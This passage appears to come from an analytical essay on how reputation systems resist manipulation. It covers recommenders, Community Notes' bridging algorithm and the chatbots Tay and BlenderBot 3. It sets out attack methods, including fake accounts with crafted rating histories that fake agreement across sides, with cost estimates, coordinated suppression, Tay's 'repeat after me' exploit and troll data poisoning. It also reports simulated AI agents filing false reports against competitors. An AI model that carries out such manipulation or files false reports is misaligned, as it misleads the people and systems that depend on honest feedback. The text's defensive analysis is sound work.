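The patient attackers in the spam-reporting simulation earned trust by mostly reporting correctly. Under the Influence Limiter, a rater who agrees with everyone else gains almost no reputation. If the prediction for a good film is already 0.88 and a rater with a reputation of 0.1 would move it to 0.9, the rater gains 0.00044, about a fiftieth of the gain in the earlier example. To gain influence, an attacker has to supply information the recommender doesn't already have.

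Suppose an attacker starts with a reputation of 0.1 and gives eleven correct ratings like the one in the example. The attacker's reputation rises to 1.07, and the total error in the target's predictions falls by at least 0.97. The attacker then uses this full influence to raise a bad product's prediction from 0.5 to 1, which adds 0.75 to the error and lowers the attacker's reputation by the same amount. The target's total error is still lower than it would have been without the attacker.

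Limiting net damage may be little comfort if the harm matters more than the help. The bound counts all errors equally, so better film predictions can offset one dangerous recommendation. A seller with a single bad product might willingly submit eleven honest ratings in order to promote it. Resnick and Sami chose to limit net damage because a fixed limit on each item would prevent good raters from gaining influence over time. An operator could add a fixed limit for items where a single mistake would be serious.

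Speed can also break the bound. The bound holds only if one item is settled before the rater uses the same reputation on another. If someone with a reputation of 0.1 rates 20 bad items before the target has tried any of them, and each rating raises a prediction from 0.5 to 0.54, the total damage is 0.83. The operator can prevent this by dividing the reputation among the ratings still awaiting an outcome. Each of the 20 ratings would then move its prediction only a twentieth as far. This limits bursts without requiring the operator to decide whether they are suspicious, but it also slows down honest people who rate many items at once.

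The theorem also counts only the immediate effect of a rating. In collaborative filtering, a rating can also change how the recommender interprets later ratings, and an attacker who knows the algorithm can exploit this. Resnick and Sami left protection against such attacks to future work, along with safe ways to combine evidence from several targets. If reputation earned with one target counted for others, an attacker could create fake targets to approve the fake raters' opinions.

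### When the truth is never revealed

All of this depends on observing an outcome, which in a recommender is the target's own later rating. Even in recommenders, that rating is often missing. If fake raters lower a film's predicted rating and the target therefore never watches it, they keep their reputation because there is no later rating to compare with theirs. An operator could collect some of the missing ratings by showing a few randomly chosen items regardless of their predictions, but this would make some recommendations worse.

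The problem is much larger for an AI assistant. The operator can check some responses, such as code that has to pass a test or a forecast about an event that has since happened. But most users don't report back on whether medical advice worked or a summary left out something important. A later thumbs-up is only another opinion, possibly from someone who can't judge the response either.

Researchers have proposed several ways to judge raters without knowing the truth. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) score each rater by how well their report predicts another rater's report. They proved that honesty is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no one gains by lying as long as everyone else is honest. This offers little protection if one party controls both raters. *Solidago* (2022), the scoring system behind the website tournesol.app, bases users' voting rights on prior trust and on who vouches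 for them, so its protection depends on who receives trust initially. X's Community Notes scores contributors partly by whether their ratings match the eventual verdict on a note, which itself comes from users' ratings.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) presents a protocol that doesn't assume each item has one correct rating for everyone. It lets groups with incompatible tastes coexist and guarantees each group of honest users a payoff nearly as good as if they had known the best items in advance. This suits restaurants and films, where people can reasonably disagree, but on a factual question, a group that shares a false belief might be satisfied with a wrong answer.

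### A simpler score for agents that report one another

Many systems use Beta reputation, which estimates a person's reliability from how often they have been right and wrong. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, used it in simulations where AI agents compete and can report one another for breaking rules. An agent with v valid and f false reports has the reputation

(2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + f)

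A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. One false report lowers this to 2/4, while one valid report raises it to 3/4. When an agent reports another, the system adds the reporter's reputation to the accused agent's suspicion score. Once that score reaches 2/3, a small language model checks the accused agent's recent behaviour and removes the agent if the report proves valid. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, but after one false report it needs support from another agent.

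Ye and Steinhardt had trained some of the agents in these simulations on bad advice and insecure code, neither of which involved reporting. In simulated markets for social media marketing and chatbots, these agents filed many false reports against their competitors. When every report led to automatic removal, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones.

Beta reputation is vulnerable to an agent that mixes valid and false reports. If half of its reports are false, its reputation settles at 1/2 however many false reports it files. Ye and Steinhardt therefore tried counting each false report k times. They then tried increasing the weight with each false report, so that the first counts k times, the second 2k times, and so on. The table shows the effect with k = 3.

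| Reports so far | Simple score | False reports count triple | Escalating penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 false | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 valid, 10 false | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 95 valid, 5 false | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| 950 valid, 50 false | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.20 |

The escalating penalty beat the simple score in 10 of 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent. But it can also hurt honest agents, as the last two rows show. Both records contain 5% false reports, yet the more active reporter loses most of its influence because its mistakes never expire. This matters little in the simulations, which lasted only 15 rounds, but a system that runs for years would need to let old mistakes expire.

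Beta reputation is easier to calculate than the Influence Limiter and doesn't require a numerical prediction. However, it rewards a report of an obvious violation as much as one that reveals something new, and it gives newcomers substantial influence at once. An attacker who can create 1,000 new accounts gets 1,000 chances to trigger a check. Both methods also need someone to decide which reports were right. Here a language model makes that decision, so an attacker who can fool the model can earn a good reputation.

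Past accuracy is also a poor guide to an agent that has just changed its behaviour. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of AI agents that debate a question and vote on the answer, where three malicious agents with excellent records might outvote seven honest ones. Its method adjusts each agent's weight by the quality of its current answer and caps the combined influence of agents built on the same language model. On mathematics problems, its accuracy under attack averaged 62.0%, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative. The cap requires knowing each agent's provenance, specifically which language model it uses.

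### The case for fast learning

Making raters wait for influence delays what the recommender can learn from them, and there is good evidence that delay reduces accuracy. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built its recommender to send updated values to the live system about once a minute. *Monolith* reports a simulation that measured the benefit on a public set of ad clicks. The accuracy measure was AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one.

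| Time between updates | AUC with continued training | AUC without it |
|---:|---:|---:|
| About 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| About 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| About 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Most of the benefit came from continuing to train at all. Shortening the update interval from five hours to one added 0.12 percentage points, and shortening it from an hour to half an hour added only 0.02. In a week-long test with live ads, continued training improved AUC by 14% to 18% each day compared with batch training. The test compared only these two methods, so it doesn't show how much worse hourly updates would have been than updates every minute.

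Newer measurements also favour short delays. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* compared a model that received no updates for an hour with one updated every ten minutes. The model without updates had an AUC 0.19% to 2.24% lower, depending on the dataset. The largest loss occurred on ad-click data from the same company that supplied the data for ByteDance's simulation. The differences in that simulation were much smaller, so the value of speed depends heavily on the model and the test. The paper also cites industry studies in which AUC gains of only 0.03% to 0.07% raised revenue by 0.4% to 2.4%.

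*Mutable Low-Rank Sketches for Retrain-Free Recommendation* (2026) describes a recommender that can use a new rating within 2.5 milliseconds in 95% of cases. A conventional method took 200 milliseconds but was slightly more accurate in the same test, with a typical error of 0.809 rather than 0.818.

A system can respond quickly to each user without letting that user quickly affect everyone else. *X-split Argus* (Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes an ad-ranking model that takes a user's recent clicks as input, so new behaviour can change that user's ads before any retraining. The model's weights, which all users share, are updated with those clicks one to two days later. The model's advantage over the existing system, measured by a standard prediction error, was 0.81%. When the researchers kept each user's history current but stopped updating the weights, that advantage shrank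 by only about 0.05 percentage points a day. This system would therefore lose little of its advantage if its operators took an extra day to inspect feedback. Much longer delays can cause larger losses. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) found that a model whose weights were six months old lost 3.40 points of its gain.

Fresh data can also make a model worse. *Trinity* (2026) describes a recommender for new users, whose behaviour changes so quickly that some days' data are misleading. Each day's model replaces the old one only if it ranks items better and its predicted click rates are about as accurate as before. This check protects against noise as well as attacks, though it might miss an attack that affects only a few items.

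ByteDance's experience with server failures suggests that an operator can also set some feedback aside without much harm. The company backs up its training servers only once a day. It estimated that a failure every ten days would erase one day of learning from about 15,000 of 15 million users, and it observed almost no loss of quality. Holding back a similarly small amount of suspicious feedback for a day would probably have little effect on overall accuracy. It could affect newcomers more, because their feedback is more likely to look suspicious, while server failures affect users at random.

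## Community Notes: requiring agreement from people who usually disagree

Contributors to Community Notes, a program on X (formerly Twitter), write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and an algorithm uses these ratings to decide which notes everyone sees. The algorithm is based on which raters agree with one another. X can't reward accurate raters as the Influence Limiter does, because no later event settles whether a note was helpful.

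Community Notes began in 2021 as Birdwatch. An early version decided by simple majority, which gives control to whichever side brings more people. X now displays a note only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, a method called bridging. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who include members of X's Community Notes team, describe and attack the algorithm behind it in *Gaming Consensus*. They report that Meta uses the same core algorithm and that TikTok and Google run similar programs.

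Bridging measures source diversity by how much people have disagreed in the past. Agreement between two strangers with the same politics counts for less than agreement between two with opposing politics, even when everyone is honest. A detector of coordinated accounts would treat both pairs the same.

### How the algorithm separates helpfulness from viewpoint

The algorithm converts each rating to a number: 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. It then models the rating as

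predicted rating = μ + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Here μ is the average over all ratings, and the rater term is high for people who call most notes helpful. The viewpoints are positions on a single scale. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their viewpoints is positive and the predicted rating goes up. The algorithm searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings, with no separate data on what contributors believe. If two groups keep rating the same notes in opposite ways, placing them at opposite ends of the scale reproduces their ratings well. On X the scale typically corresponds to political orientation.

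Publication depends on the note term, which has to reach 0.40. The note's own viewpoint also has to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and X applies some further tests. When the algorithm fits these values, it penalises large ones, and it penalises the note term five times as strongly as viewpoint. It therefore attributes support that could be due to either mostly to viewpoint. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculated that the penalty on the note term has the same effect as giving every note about nine extra ratings that show no helpfulness.

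For example, suppose μ is 0.17, close to its real value, and every rater has average generosity and a viewpoint of either 0.5 or −0.5. The table gives the note's values when the raters' values stay fixed.

| Ratings | Share helpful | Note term | Note's viewpoint | Shown? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 100 helpful from one side | 100% | 0.35 | 0.89 | No |
| 100 helpful from one side, 10 not helpful from the other | 91% | 0.33 | 0.95 | No |
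| 100 helpful from one side, 10 helpful from the other | 100% | 0.68 | 0.23 | Yes |
| 10 helpful from each side | 100% | 0.57 | 0 | Yes |

One hundred helpful ratings from one side raise the note term less than ten from each side. However many more that side adds, the term never gets above 0.37. When both sides approve, viewpoint can't explain their ratings, because any viewpoint value that raises the predicted rating for one side lowers it for the other. The note term therefore has to account for the approval, and five helpful ratings from each side would be enough to raise it above 0.40.

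Raters near the middle of the scale are especially influential because viewpoint explains little of their approval. In this example, nine helpful ratings from people at zero would pass. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that the algorithm also places new raters near zero until it has enough ratings to locate them. Without other rules, a newcomer would therefore have as much influence as a truly neutral rater.

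### What contributors have to earn

X uses account history to limit this. In 2022 Twitter required contributors to have an account at least six months old, a verified phone number from a trusted US carrier and no recent violations of its rules. New contributors could only rate notes until they had raised their score from zero to five by reliably identifying helpful and unhelpful ones. They could temporarily lose the right to write notes if theirs repeatedly turned out to be unhelpful. According to BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*, the program later extended the score requirement to existing contributors because it had raised the average quality of notes so much.

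Raters also have a record. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* defines a rater's score as

(s − 10h) ÷ t

where t is the number of the rater's early ratings on notes that later received a verdict, s is how many of those matched the verdict, and h is the number of times the rater marked a clearly abusive note as helpful. The algorithm scores notes twice, and the second round leaves out anyone with a score below 0.66 or fewer than ten ratings. Someone who matched the verdict 29 times out of 30 but endorsed one abusive note has a score of 0.63, so their ratings don't count in that round. Authors can lose their influence as raters too, if they write more than one unhelpful note for every five helpful ones.

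A rating counts as early only if the rater gave it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note's verdict appeared. Otherwise people could build a good record by looking up old notes and rating them to match the verdicts.

### Notes that arrive late or never appear

Waiting for both sides to agree delays notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that X published only 8.3% of the notes written between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average of 26 hours. It also cites a study in which 74% of misleading posts with accurate notes never displayed them. Professional fact-checkers can be even slower. Laprevotte cites a median of four days for false narratives during the 2022 US midterm elections, but also reports that notes have typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement.

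Much of the delay comes from a shortage of ratings. Because of the nine extra ratings in the penalty, a note with few real ones has to do exceptionally well. The average rating, after subtracting what the raters' generosity and viewpoints explain, has to be at least

0.40 × (1 + 9 ÷ number of ratings)

That is 0.76 for a note with 10 ratings and 0.44 for one with 100. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that had passed the algorithm's other main tests, and found that a third would also have passed this one with enough further ratings of the same quality. Waiting longer wouldn't have helped many of them, since 44% of the older notes in this group received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

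Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated contributors, so they knew which notes deserved publication. With about 92 ratings per note and no dishonest raters, the algorithm generally left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished. In a smaller test where all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, it missed only 1.3%. The two tests also differed in other ways, but the size of the gap suggests that the algorithm works well mainly when it has far more ratings than X can collect.

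Authors whose notes never appear are also less likely to continue, according to Truong and colleagues. The share of authors still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% by late 2024.

### Voting a note down

Requiring agreement also lets a determined minority block notes. Truong and colleagues added coordinated raters to their simulation who marked helpful notes that leaned one way as unhelpful and rated all other notes honestly. When these raters made up about 20% of the total, the algorithm published practically none of the notes they targeted, while notes that leaned the other way were unaffected. Smaller groups could do similar damage when honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate based on viewpoint. Depending on these conditions, coordinated raters had to make up between 5% and 19% of the total to suppress 90% of the notes they targeted.

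The filter based on rater history didn't prevent this. In a related test, where the attackers marked down all helpful notes, the filter removed most of the attackers as long as there were few of them. It stopped working once they made up about 12% of raters, because their ratings had changed the verdicts that the filter used to assess them.

These percentages apply to suppressing a whole category of notes. X's data from June 2025 contained about 1.15 million raters, so 5% would be nearly 58,000 people. Removing a single note takes far fewer. In Laprevotte's simulation of X's core algorithm, one established account could bring 24% of published notes below the threshold, and five could bring down 66%. The simulation left out some of X's safeguards, so the real figures are probably lower.

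Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note on one of the channel's X posts about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note had become visible about three hours after its author proposed it, and it lost its helpful status after about a day. The reporters found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and another. They couldn't show how many subscribers voted or whether those votes removed the note. Any subscribers who were already Community Notes contributors had passed X's account checks.

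### Faking broad agreement

An attacker who wants to publish a bad note needs support from both sides. Selvam and colleagues showed that an attacker can fake this support because the algorithm infers a rater's viewpoint only from past ratings. Accounts run by one party can build different rating histories, so that the algorithm places them at different points on the scale. When they later agree on a note, the algorithm counts it as agreement between opponents. In a simulation on X's real data, 100 such accounts spanned most of the range that ordinary raters occupy.

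The number of fake ratings needed depends on how close the note already is to the threshold:

| Notes with a note term below | Share that fewer than 10 fake ratings could publish |
|---|---:|
| −0.05 (X's threshold for "not helpful") | 0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (threshold for publication) | 31.6% |

These figures assume that the accounts can reach any viewpoint found among real raters. When the accounts were limited to the narrower range from the simulation, the share for the lower half was 7.0%. Notes that raters had clearly rejected were safe in both cases.

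Selvam and colleagues estimated that manipulating one note costs $30.50, which covers prepaid phone plans for ten accounts at $3 a month each and ten ratings at 5 cents of labour each. The estimate leaves out the labour of building the accounts' rating histories. In the simulation, each account gave 100 ratings beforehand, which at the same rate would add $50 for ten accounts, though the attacker could reuse the accounts. X publishes its code and, after 48 hours, all ratings, so an attacker can estimate where each account stands. Publishing this information also made it possible for outsiders to find the weakness.

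X has responded by asking randomly chosen contributors to rate particular notes and recalculating each note's score from those ratings alone. If the result differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X doesn't display the note. Attackers can't choose which notes X asks them to rate. If X asked 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about 100 accounts for every fake rating that counted in the sample, which raises the estimated cost to about $3,000. That figure comes from the cost model, not from observed attacks. The check doesn't disadvantage honest newcomers, since anyone can be in the sample.

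X's older safeguards work better against repeated attacks. X looks for accounts whose ratings coincide across many notes, and it recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. An attacker who keeps using the same accounts becomes easier to catch, but one who saves them for a single important note may escape both checks. X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the scale. This stops a note that only one side supports, but accounts with faked histories are already on both sides. Once a bad note is visible, honest raters may still vote it down.

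### Giving better raters more weight

X's filters either count a rater or leave the rater out, and the algorithm gives everyone who passes an equal say in the note term. Goyal and colleagues proposed a weight for each rater:

predicted rating = μ + rater term + (weight × note term) + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The weight measures how closely a person's past ratings followed the notes' eventual scores, after subtracting the person's generosity and viewpoint. Goyal and colleagues also tried weighting raters by how predictable they were, but that gave the most weight to people at the ends of the scale, because strict partisans are easy to predict.

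A test of the new weights used 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On notes that drew many ratings, the weighted version needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to be as accurate as the original, so it could shorten the wait for publication. The test defined accuracy as closeness to the same model's later estimate, so it would not reveal a model that settles quickly on a wrong answer. However, the weighted version was also more accurate in simulations where the quality of each note was known.

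Goyal and colleagues also simulated groups of 10 to 80 established raters who voted down good notes from the opposing side. The weights reduced the average squared change in the targeted notes' scores by 8% to 39%. The protection is partial because most weights stay close to 1, and only 1% of raters had a weight below 0.48. A short record is also weak evidence about a rater. When the researchers split each person's ratings into two random halves and measured this trait in each, the correlation between the halves was 0.41 overall, but 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings.

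The researchers warned that attackers could build such a reputation by rating honestly on many notes, then use their increased weight on a few targets. A large enough group could also shift the note scores that the algorithm uses to calculate every rater's weight. In their version, new raters start with a weight of 1. Starting them at 0 would make manipulation harder, but notes would need more ratings before the algorithm could score them reliably.

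### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposed a different change, which keeps X's estimates of raters but replaces the threshold for notes. To be published, a new note would need evidence at least as strong as that for five notes X had already published, meaning that it matched or beat each of them on eight measures. There are four measures for each side of the scale: the amount of support, the amount of opposition, the number of raters, and the number of raters far from the middle. No note that X had rated unhelpful could have evidence at least as strong as the new note's, and the new note would still have to pass after one additional vote of maximum opposition.

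The proposal also removes an oddity in the present algorithm, which can score a note higher when a rater calls it unhelpful than when the same rater calls it helpful. Suppose 20 people at −0.5 have rated a note helpful, which gives it a note term of 0.31. If someone at −1 also rates it helpful, the note term stays at about 0.31, but if that person rates it unhelpful, the term rises to 0.34. It rises because disapproval from a more extreme member of the same side makes viewpoint a worse explanation for the others' approval. Selvam and colleagues found the same effect. Under the precedent rule, additional support can't make a note lose its place.

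Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. It would have published 75.4% of the notes that X published and 35,945 that X did not. For the notes that both would have published, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours. The mean was 9.3 hours because the rule saved the most time on the slowest notes. Randomly sampled raters called the additional notes helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for all the notes that X published.

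Laprevotte acknowledged that publishing on less evidence makes promotion easier for attackers. The table shows, in simulations, the share of targets that established accounts could change with X's core algorithm alone and with the precedent rule added.

| Coordinated accounts | Published notes suppressed: core alone | With precedent rule | Pending notes promoted: core alone | With precedent rule |
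|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 24.4% | 5.6% | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 66.4% | 52.5% | 4.0% | 17.7% |
| 20 | 92.6% | 91.8% | 66.5% | 69.3% |

The rule makes little difference against 20 accounts. Against five accounts, it reduces suppression by about a fifth but more than quadruples promotion. A stricter version requires a note to pass even without one of its strong supporting votes. This lowers the promotion rate for five accounts to 11.9%, but it also cuts the additional notes to 19,927 and the median lead to about ten minutes.

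### Agreement about facts and safety

There is a good argument for using bridging even on factual questions, such as whether a vaccine causes an injury, where the truth doesn't depend on who agrees. Most raters can't investigate a claim thoroughly, and political loyalty influences what they believe. If people with opposing loyalties accept the same note, loyalty to one side can't explain their agreement. Laprevotte cites research in which medical professionals judged 98% of X's notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. Acceptance by both sides also affects how well a correction works. In Twitter's 2022 surveys, people who saw a note were 20% to 40% less likely to agree with the misleading post, and in the last of these surveys, supporters of different parties found the notes about equally informative.

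But the accuracy of published notes doesn't show how many accurate notes went unpublished. If one side rejects a well-established fact, the algorithm can't distinguish a note stating that fact from a partisan one. Columbia Journalism Review found that an account with over 130,000 followers regularly posted vaccine misinformation and rarely received a visible note. One note appeared 12 days after the post. The bridging rule doesn't explain every missing note, since nobody had proposed one for another misleading vaccine post that got 25,000 views in a day.

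People who disagree about politics can share a mistake about medicine, especially if they learned it from the same place. Their political diversity then adds little evidence. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) studied the use of X's single scale in 13 countries and asked what it captures in countries with several political divides. More scales might help, but Selvam and colleagues warned that the algorithm could then look for agreement between people who differ in their taste for humour or writing style. An expert who spots an error that everyone else misses also looks like a poor rater at first. Goyal and colleagues expect such experts to regain their weight once other raters agree with them, but that may be too late for the note in question.

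X shows no note while the two sides disagree. That may be acceptable for a dispute about a politician's record, but not for a post recommending a dangerous dose of a drug. Requiring agreement before anything changes preserves the current state even if it is unsafe, so the rule makes sense for removing a warning but should not be the only way to add one. Isabel Holmes, a researcher at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told Columbia Journalism Review that platforms should combine notes with traditional moderation and pay people to do it.

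## Tay and BlenderBot 3: chatbots that learned from the public

X can withhold a note until both sides approve of it, but a chatbot has to answer within seconds. If it also learns from its conversations, one user can influence what it tells the next. Microsoft's Tay is the best-known example of this going wrong, although the public evidence that Tay learned its worst remarks from users is weak.

### What happened to Tay

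Microsoft released Tay on March 23, 2016, as an experimental chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24. It talked to people on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. According to Fortune (2016), Microsoft had trained it on anonymised public data and expected it to get smarter the more people talked to it. Tay would also record conversations to adapt its replies to each person.

Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, gave the company's account in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). Microsoft had built filters into Tay, stress-tested it and studied how diverse groups of users interacted with it. The company also had experience with XiaoIce, a chatbot that some 40 million people used in China. But within a day of Tay's launch, "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" exploited a vulnerability, and Tay posted offensive words and images. Microsoft took it offline after about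 16 hours. Lee admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack" but did not describe the vulnerability.

Outsiders soon identified a feature of Tay that users had likely exploited. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) compiled a timeline from tweets and forum posts. Users of 4chan started a thread about Tay at 11:00 and provoked it more or less at random for several hours. At about 16:50, someone discovered that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me", and five minutes later instructions appeared on 4chan.

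Tay learned from a sentence it repeated on request only if the text also entered its training data. Otherwise, the sentence appeared in one tweet and Tay's replies to other people stayed the same. Accounts differ on which happened. PCWorld reported that many people believed Tay also learned the phrases, though Lee had not said so. A case study from MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, treats the learning as fact. According to the version reposted by PromptRiskDB, the commands skewed Tay's data until it used the language unprompted with innocent users. The blogger made a similar claim at first, but withdrew it the same day after finding no evidence that Tay had reused the repeated text. The blogger had no access to Tay's code, so the lack of evidence doesn't rule out learning.

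A news report in the AI Incident Database found that users had dictated many of the nastiest of Tay's more than 96,000 tweets. But Tay also produced some offensive tweets without being told what to say. When someone asked, in an otherwise unremarkable conversation, whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay brought up Hitler. It could have learned that association from users that day or from the data Microsoft had trained it on before the launch.

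The right defence depends on which explanation is correct. *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) noted that Tay couldn't judge the credibility of the people it talked to, and suggested that being able to do so might have kept them from teaching it objectionable speech. If Tay was learning from users, giving hostile ones less weight could have helped, as could a longer delay between updates. Neither would have stopped tweets made with the repeat command, because one request from any account produced the tweet at once. To stop those, Microsoft needed to remove the command or check tweets before posting them. The paper also called for human monitoring, especially on the first day, but Tay posted 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, or 100 a minute. At six seconds per tweet, checking them all would have taken ten people working without a break.

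The blog also quotes a developer whose own chatbot did seem to learn from abuse. It became racist a day or two after activation, apparently because of one particularly vitriolic user, whom the developer identified from the logs. The developer let it keep learning from other people, but months later it still made an occasional racist remark. This is only one person's account, but it illustrates the value of keeping provenance records.

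### A benchmark with helpers and trolls

Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 on a public website where American adults could talk to it and rate its replies. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to learn from these users without learning from malicious ones. Theirs seems to be the first published attempt to weight a public chatbot's users by their conduct, although Zheleva and colleagues had already done something similar for people who reported spam.

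Their benchmark, SafetyMix, simulates about 20 users who each contribute around ten messages and label them safe or unsafe. A small language model then learns from these 200 or so labels to classify new messages. Paid workers wrote the messages and deliberately made half of them hard to classify, for example by being offensive without swearing. Ju and colleagues knew the correct labels, so they could corrupt some in a controlled way. In each test, half the users were helpers and the other half were trolls of a single kind.

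| User | Messages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | Ordinary | Correct |
| Troll | Ordinary | Wrong 80% of the time |
| Master troll | Hard | Wrong 80% of the time |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary | Random 80% of the time |
| Safe troll | Ordinary and hard | Always "safe" |
| Unsafe troll | Ordinary and hard | Always "unsafe" |
| Gaslight troll | Hard and unsafe only | Always "safe" |

The trained model then classified 1,000 new messages, of which 900 were safe. The error rate is the average of the rates for safe and unsafe messages, so a model that calls everything safe gets 50%, not 10%.

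### Judging messages and judging users

The simplest defence, per-example removal, considers each label separately:

1. Divide the labelled messages into several groups. The published instructions use three.
2. For each group, train a model on the other groups and use it to predict the labels in this one.
3. Remove every message whose label disagrees with the prediction.
4. Train a model on the rest, use it to clean the small validation set that determines when training stops, and then train the final classifier.

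One variant flips the disputed labels instead of removing the messages. Another, soft bootstrapping, keeps every message and trains the model toward a blend of the user's label and its own prediction.

Per-user removal makes the same predictions but counts how often each user disagrees with them. If a user's share of disagreements exceeds a threshold, the method discards all of that user's messages. A combined method does this first, then removes the disputed messages of the remaining users.

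The last method, Soft PURR (per-user robust removal), gives each message x a score:

score(x) = α × f(x) + (1 − α) × average f of the user's other messages

Here f is the probability that the prediction model assigns to the user's label, and α determines how much the message itself counts. The method removes messages that score below a threshold. Suppose α and the threshold are both 0.5. A label with an f of 0.55 would pass on its own, but if the user's other labels average 0.2, its score is 0.375 and the method removes it. A good record can also protect an honest user who disagrees with the model, since a label with an f of 0.3 would fail on its own but scores 0.6 if the user's other labels average 0.9.

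The table shows the final classifier's error rates. The last column shows what happens when someone who knows the truth removes the troll data.

| Trolls in the data | No defence | Per-example removal | Per-user removal | Combined | Soft PURR | Perfect removal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Troll | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Master troll | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
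| Safe troll | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe troll | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Lazy troll | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Gaslight troll | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

Ju and colleagues' conclusion that user-level methods work best holds only for methods that also examine individual messages. Per-user removal alone never beat per-example removal. It discards a troll's correct labels and keeps all the wrong labels of any troll who stays under the threshold. Combining the two methods gave the lowest error for four kinds of troll and tied for the lowest with lazy trolls. With standard trolls, the combined method found 83% of the troll examples, compared with 68% for per-example removal, but 46% of what it removed was not troll data.

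No method improved on ordinary training against gaslight trolls. The helpers in this test supplied no correctly labelled examples of the hard, unsafe messages these trolls used, so the prediction models had little data that contradicted the trolls' labels. Per-user removal discarded 63% of the trolls' messages and none of the helpers', yet the error rate rose to 38%. Ju and colleagues suspected that the lopsided data was part of the problem.

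All these methods use a model trained on everyone's labels, including the trolls', to assess users, so they depend on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones. When half the labels were wrong, ordinary training did no better than guessing.

Ju and colleagues also tested Soft PURR on real conversations with BlenderBot 3. Paid workers judged 527 messages from 81 conversations, with three workers per message. In the deployment data, they considered 31% of users' messages poor, and 42% of those rude or inappropriate. An existing safety classifier scored each message, and Soft PURR combined that score with the average for the user's other messages. At several settings of α, the combined score identified poor messages better than the individual scores did. The paper reports the improvement as a curve rather than a single figure. The test measured how users wrote and did not check whether their ratings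 were honest.

### BlenderBot 3x

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes BlenderBot 3x, an improved version of BlenderBot 3 trained on the public's conversations with the chatbot. Meta had collected more than 353,000 conversations containing over 6.2 million messages, and 155,000 pieces of feedback. The experiments used about 5.2 million of the messages.

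The researchers called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, so a single flag was enough in a conversation of fewer than 20 messages. They classed 26% of conversations as adversarial. Paid workers rated only 46% of users' messages in these conversations as good, compared with 75% in the others.

Xu and colleagues filtered users at two stages. They first trained a reward model on users' ratings and discarded all ratings from users who disagreed too often with its predictions. This raised the reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on 22,928 ratings from paid workers reached 88.8%, although the public supplied about four times as many. Paying for careful ratings therefore helped much more than filtering the free ones, and combining the two gave 89.2%.

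To train the chatbot itself, the researchers used the reward model and a safety classifier to sort BlenderBot's past replies into good and bad for preference tuning. The second filter then excluded good replies from conversations with users who had written unsafe messages. After three rounds, paid workers rated 94.4% of the new model's replies as good, up from 85.3%, and the share of inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. In 957 public conversations, users liked 3.47% of its replies, up from 2.12%, and disliked 1.40%, down from 1.63%.

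These figures measure the whole training process, and the user filter's contribution is unknown because Xu and colleagues did not report results for a version of the final model trained without it. The paid workers judged replies only in conversations that had been safe up to that point. In tests of a smaller version with 3 billion parameters, training on good and bad replies did not make the chatbot safer with hostile users, and the share of safe replies in the most adversarial conversations fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. That share rose above 99% when the researchers also trained the model to change the subject in unsafe conversations.

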